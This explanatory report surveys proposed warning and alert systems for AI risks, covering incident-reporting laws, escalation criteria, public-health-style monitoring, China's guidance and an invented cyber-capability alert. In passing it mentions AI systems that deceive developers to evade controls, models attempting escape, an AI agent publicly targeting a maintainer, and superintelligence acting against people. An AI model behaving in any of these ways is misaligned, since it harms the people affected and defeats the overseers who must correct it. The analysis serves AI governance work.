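Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability. For cyber abilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October. AISI estimates the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The LessWrong post *How far behind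 are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true gap may be wider.

AISI treats this gap as preparation time for defenders, but they do not get all of it. In the earlier nine-month example, up to two months pass before the next test detects the ability, and the developer takes another month to decide what to do. If it warns the public only then, the time left before open-weight models reach the dangerous level is:

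| Lag of open-weight models | Trigger at the dangerous level | Trigger at half that level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 5.7 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 8.7 months |

The right-hand column assumes that the ability doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks. Defenders who need six months would be ready in only one of the four cases. The lags are measured between released models, so a developer can give defenders more time by warning them while its model is still only in internal use.

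Closing the island of Whakaari would have protected every visitor, but safeguards on a single AI model protect people only until an equivalent model without them appears. After that, safety depends on hospitals, software makers and others having used the interval to strengthen their defences. They can prepare for such a model but cannot stop it, just as Hawaii can prepare for a tsunami from a distant earthquake. The first warning therefore has to reach them as well as the developer's own staff.

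Official checks do not yet fit this problem well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models does not appear to cover open-source ones. But it also reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

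### Would a superintelligence give any warning?

The comparison so far assumes that a danger gives warning signs before it arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject this assumption for a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Their online essay *Will there be warning shots?* argues that such a system would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from, and that people would already have lost by the time it acted against them.

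Any disaster that serves as a warning would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The danger also doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no stage at which AI is alarming but still safe. People also get used to small warning signs, so it is no longer news when models try a little harder to escape than they did last year.

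Even a large shock would probably not help, according to the essay, which cites Covid-19 as an example. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but governments did not respond to that possibility by banning the riskiest virus research.

The usual reply is that a capability trigger depends on tests of earlier, weaker systems, which lack a superintelligence's power over their testers. If the ability doubles every 4.7 months, a trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level gives people three doublings, or about 14 months, to build defences or to stop, whatever the final system would do.

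This works only if the dangerous ability develops from something testers can already measure. Nobody knows what an eighth of a superintelligence would look like. But if a superintelligence is likely to come from AI systems that do AI research, as many in the field expect, a trigger on automated research would go off earlier. The reply is weaker against a sudden jump, such as the one on AISI's Zero Energy test.

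A trigger also gains no time if people ignore it, and responses to AI warnings have been mixed. The essay, written in August 2025, calls the response to the warning signs up to then "a collective shrug". The response to the Hugging Face attack was stronger. OpenAI called it a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro, and paused some of its work, while Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation. But OpenAI's staff had not acted on the earlier signs, and the paused training restarted within weeks.

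Yudkowsky and Soares accept that warnings will be much more useful if people prepare for them now, so they agree with defenders of triggers that the response has to be decided beforehand. They disagree about where to set the trigger, because they think the signs already visible justify halting the development of the most advanced AI. Even if that is too strict, they have a point that a reassuring test of today's model is poor evidence about a far more capable successor.

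## What alert systems have been proposed for AI, and how do they use these lessons?

Before people can prepare for AI warnings, someone has to decide what counts as a warning sign, who reports it and who responds. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have started with incidents, in which something has already gone wrong. Several researchers have since borrowed from public health and civil defence to design something closer to an alert system. Most of their designs also start from incidents, and few would react to a new model's abilities alone.

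### Reporting rules that wait for harm

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Zhang and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report.

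These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended.

The reporting requirements also apply only to events that meet the legal definition. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. If a thief copied a model that helps people build weapons, California would require no report until somebody used the copy to cause such harm, and the developer would probably never see that use. All four kinds of "serious incident" in the AI Act also require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The EU code's five-day rule on security breaches fills part of this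 gap for companies that follow the code.

Gomez and colleagues found one trigger that does not require confirmed harm, a clause in SB 53 about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

For a few diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new influenza viruses in people, countries must notify WHO of even a single case. Gomez and colleagues want the same rule for AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm.

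Smallpox is an unusually good trigger for an alert because a laboratory can confirm it and, since the disease no longer circulates, even one case is an emergency. The theft of a model's weights is about as clear-cut. But a model's help with a weapon can range from a textbook fact to a working protocol, and issuing an international alert for every such answer would cause many false alarms.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

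Gomez and colleagues turned the idea into eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates at once.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
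5. What kind of harm did it do, and does the harm reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries too?

The result is "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard". Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten cases:

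| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Many chatbot users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
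| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
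| A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with an obvious link to AI, such as the spying campaign. The Grok and chatbot cases escalated only because the fourth criterion let the researchers add up many small harms. Even then, the scoring is hard to follow, because severity has to reach level 4 and Gomez and colleagues report that neither case scored above 3 in any single category of harm. The outcome seems to depend on their judgement of how severe the small harms were in total.

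The school shooting did not meet the criteria because AI did not cause it. But OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, and allegedly nobody passed the warning on, as happened at Armero. The criteria do not cover failures to pass on a warning.

The test also cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce, because Gomez and colleagues chose ten notable cases and scored them themselves. To estimate that, they would need a large sample of ordinary incidents, scored by people who had not designed the criteria.

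The third and eighth criteria can trigger an alert before anyone is hurt. But all eight apply only to events in real use, so a worrying test result on an unreleased model would not enter the process.

### Harm that is scattered, unmeasurable or always there

Gomez and colleagues describe four design faults, including waiting for harm and judging each incident alone. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, equivalent to about 160,000 a day. Each image might rate 2 or 3 for severity on its own, and SB 53 has no provision for adding them up. EU banking rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause.

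A third fault is a legal threshold that a developer cannot test. The AI Act covers infringements of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", and a company would have to list every such obligation and work out what a breach of each looks like in its own data. SB 53's thresholds are easy to check but very high. An incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. The bank rules use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

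The last fault is treating an ongoing problem as a single event. OpenAI reported risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people. An alert that went off whenever such harm existed would never end. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal rate and alerting people when the actual rate departs from it, as banks do with fraud losses. OpenAI's figures imply about 700 million weekly users, so a rise from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent would mean 70,000 more people with these risk factors each week.

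Volcano observatories judge new tremors against a volcano's usual level of activity. They have years of readings from the same instruments, but each AI company defines and measures AI harm in its own way. Until the companies agree on categories, each one in effect sets its own baseline.

### Counting incidents as epidemiologists count cases

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, start from public databases of AI incidents, which consist mostly of news reports. They want to sort each type of incident, such as fraud with faked video, into one of six phases:

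| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has levelled off but is high |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but are less frequent and less severe |
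| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work |

Officials might only keep watch during the first two phases and send investigators during the next two. The later phases combine frequency and severity in one label, a combination that caused confusion during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

A raw count of news reports is a poor guide to the phase, so Abraham and colleagues correct it for three distortions. The numbers in these examples are invented:

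- **Reporting delay.** Reports can arrive months late. If 60 per cent of incidents usually appear in the database within three months, and it holds 12 from the last quarter, the true number is probably nearer 20.
- **Exposure.** More use brings more incidents. If crashes of self-driving cars rise from 10 to 20 while the distance driven rises from 1 million to 4 million miles, the rate has halved, from 10 to 5 per million miles.
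- **Media attention.** Journalists look for similar stories after a famous case. The researchers use the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from public interest.

They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days. They assigned a phase to each of 85 months twice, once from news reports and once from the official record, and the two agreed in only 15.3 per cent of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for pure chance and 1 for a perfect match, was therefore

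(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Some of this failure was unavoidable. The news database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. The official record also includes minor collisions that no newspaper would report. Still, officials would have learned almost nothing about the phase in the official record from a trigger based on the news count.

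### Experts instead of automatic triggers

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of specialists should declare the phase, using the corrected counts as one piece of evidence. Reports may increase because cars became more dangerous, because companies put more of them on the road or because reporters became more interested. Specialists can often work out which by reading the reports, but an automatic trigger cannot. The researchers read the reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023.

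This is weak evidence for expert panels. The researchers acted as the panel after studying the official data, and they found changes in the number of cars, not in how safe each car was. A fairer test would give the news reports to specialists who had not seen the official figures.

Their study of deepfakes also shows how much discretion a declaration involves. They analysed 296 incidents and found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged. Under their full set of rules, the new period would have been "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. The choice is defensible, but a panel making it should publish its reasons and its members' names, as WHO learned to do. The researchers found the March 2022 turning point using data up to September 2025,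 so it is unclear whether anybody could have spotted it in April 2022.

There is demand for such declarations. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed much the same claim to a "study".

The phases describe harm that people have already suffered. This works for fraud, where there are cases to count, but a type of catastrophe that has never happened stays in the first phase until one occurs.

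### Has China set alert colours for AI?

China divides emergency management into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues show what each could mean for AI:

- Prevention and preparedness: developers write down capability thresholds and the safeguards for each.
- Monitoring and early warning: they test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests, and work with computing providers to look for AI systems copying themselves.
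- Response and rescue: they restrict or withdraw the model and report to the authorities.
- Recovery and reconstruction: they investigate without assigning blame, then rehearse what went wrong.

In September 2025, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted a guide on this pattern for emergencies involving AI services that generate text, images and other content. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and ranks them by the importance of the service and data affected, business losses and harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* lists four levels in the draft: "particularly severe", "severe", "moderate" and "general".

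In China, companies must immediately report generative AI security incidents of "Level 3 and above", according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. Chinese emergency scales usually give the most severe level the lowest number, and Werner (2024), in *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, reports that the draft guide labels critical incidents Grade 1. If the final guide uses the same order, only the mildest incidents are exempt from immediate reporting.

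These levels grade incidents that have already begun, so they are not alert levels. China has colour-coded alert levels for natural disasters, accidents and public-health emergencies, running from blue through yellow and orange to red. The summaries of TC260's guide mention automatic alerts but no colours. Officials could plausibly extend the colours to AI, since the National Emergency Response Plan already classes cybersecurity and data-security incidents as accidents. According to China Briefing, a draft standard that TC260 released in July 2026 grades AI applications rather than incidents.

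Chinese agencies have warned the public about AI without assigning an alert level. In early 2026, companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core business data. The team identified a specific danger from what the software could do, but did not say how probable it was. Regulators restricted OpenClaw's use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

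Developers of public AI services already have to register their models and check them for 31 security risks, mostly concerning content, discrimination and reliability. To make early warning more systematic, Zhang and colleagues propose adding dangerous-capability evaluations to these checks and requiring every developer to keep a policy with thresholds above its current model's abilities. These measures would catch a dangerous ability before release, but only if someone had thought to test for it.

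### Filing plans and pooling secrets

A warning is of little use if everyone waits for someone else to act on it, as happened at Whakaari. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such gaps in advance. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans.

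Suppose a developer files a plan to restrict a dangerous model as soon as the ministry asks, and the ministry files a plan to ask as soon as the developer warns it. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave each party waiting for the other to act. The authority could find this problem in an afternoon by reading the two plans together.

Mengesha would reward good plans with easier access to government contracts or computing power, and might require a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act. If acting would cost a company $200 million in lost sales and the authority would catch half of such failures, the bond would need to exceed $400 million. Mengesha concedes that companies may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, or influence which scenarios the panel chooses. Regular exercises would expose some of the empty plans. Companies could use their plans to respond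 to dangerous abilities and incidents, but the registry would not detect the abilities or count the incidents.

Events in June 2026 showed the need for agreed procedures. On June 12, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company disputed the decision and said it was prompted by a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an essay on the security site War on the Rocks, Hersman (2026) compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

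Hersman calls for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and companies would pool what they know about possible misuse. Of the proposals here, it comes closest to assessing a model's ability together with the likely harm. Developers do not know who is trying to make weapons. Intelligence agencies may know, but they keep the information secret. Hersman thinks the gap in information sharing is worst in biology, because governments and companies already have ways to share information about cyber attacks but nothing similar for biological threats.

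Such a centre could warn officials before any harm occurred. But it would depend on secret evidence, so the public could not check its judgement. A hospital would benefit only if the centre turned its findings into advice it could publish.

### An invented alert

None of these proposals would by itself give the public a graded warning about a model that has shown a worrying capability in testing but has not harmed anyone. SB 53 would not require an incident report in that case, and Abraham and colleagues would place the danger in their first phase. The example below shows what such a warning might contain. Everything in it is invented except the doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, which is the AI Security Institute's estimate.

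A national testing institute regards a model as dangerous once it can complete, in 80 per cent of attempts, cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Detection, decisions and safeguards may take nine months in all, so the institute has set its early trigger at 11 hours. On March 1 it finds that an unreleased model has reached 13 hours. Getting from 13 to 40 takes about 1.6 doublings, so a successor will arrive there within nine months if the doubling time stays below about 5.5 months. The institute publishes this alert:

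| Part of the alert | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | 2 of 4, "Prepare" (previously 1, "Normal precautions") |
| What the level measures | Ability to attack computer systems |
| Exposure, rated separately | Low: 200 vetted users |
| Stated probability | 55 to 80 per cent that this developer has a model at the 40-hour level by December 1; no estimate of the chance of a serious attack |
| Who announces it | The institute, which does not need the developer's consent |
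| Action by the developer | Start building the full safeguards now; admit only vetted users; allow monthly tests |
| Action by others | Hospitals, utilities and software makers install overdue security updates and test their backups within 30 days; everybody else carries on as usual |
| Next review | June 1, or within a week of a result that could change the level |
| Evidence that would raise it | A model reaches 25 hours, or breaks into a defended test network without human help |
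| Evidence that would lower it | A repeat with new tasks gives less than 11 hours, or the model fails most of the tasks after software makers repair the flaws it used |

Three months without an attack would not lower the alert level. If somebody stole the model's weights, the exposure rating would rise, the alert level would stay the same, and the institute would tell hospitals to hurry. On December 1, anyone could check whether the forecast had come true.

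If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the dangerous model would arrive after about 7.6 months. Decisions would take one month and safeguards six, which would leave less than three weeks to spare.

The weakest assumption is that danger begins at 40 hours, because nobody has established such a threshold. If danger began at 20 hours instead, the dangerous model would arrive in about 2.9 months and the safeguards would be four months late. The institute should publish both dates. The hospitals would finish their 30-day tasks in time in either case, but if the earlier date were right, the developer could protect people only by holding back the successor until its safeguards were ready.
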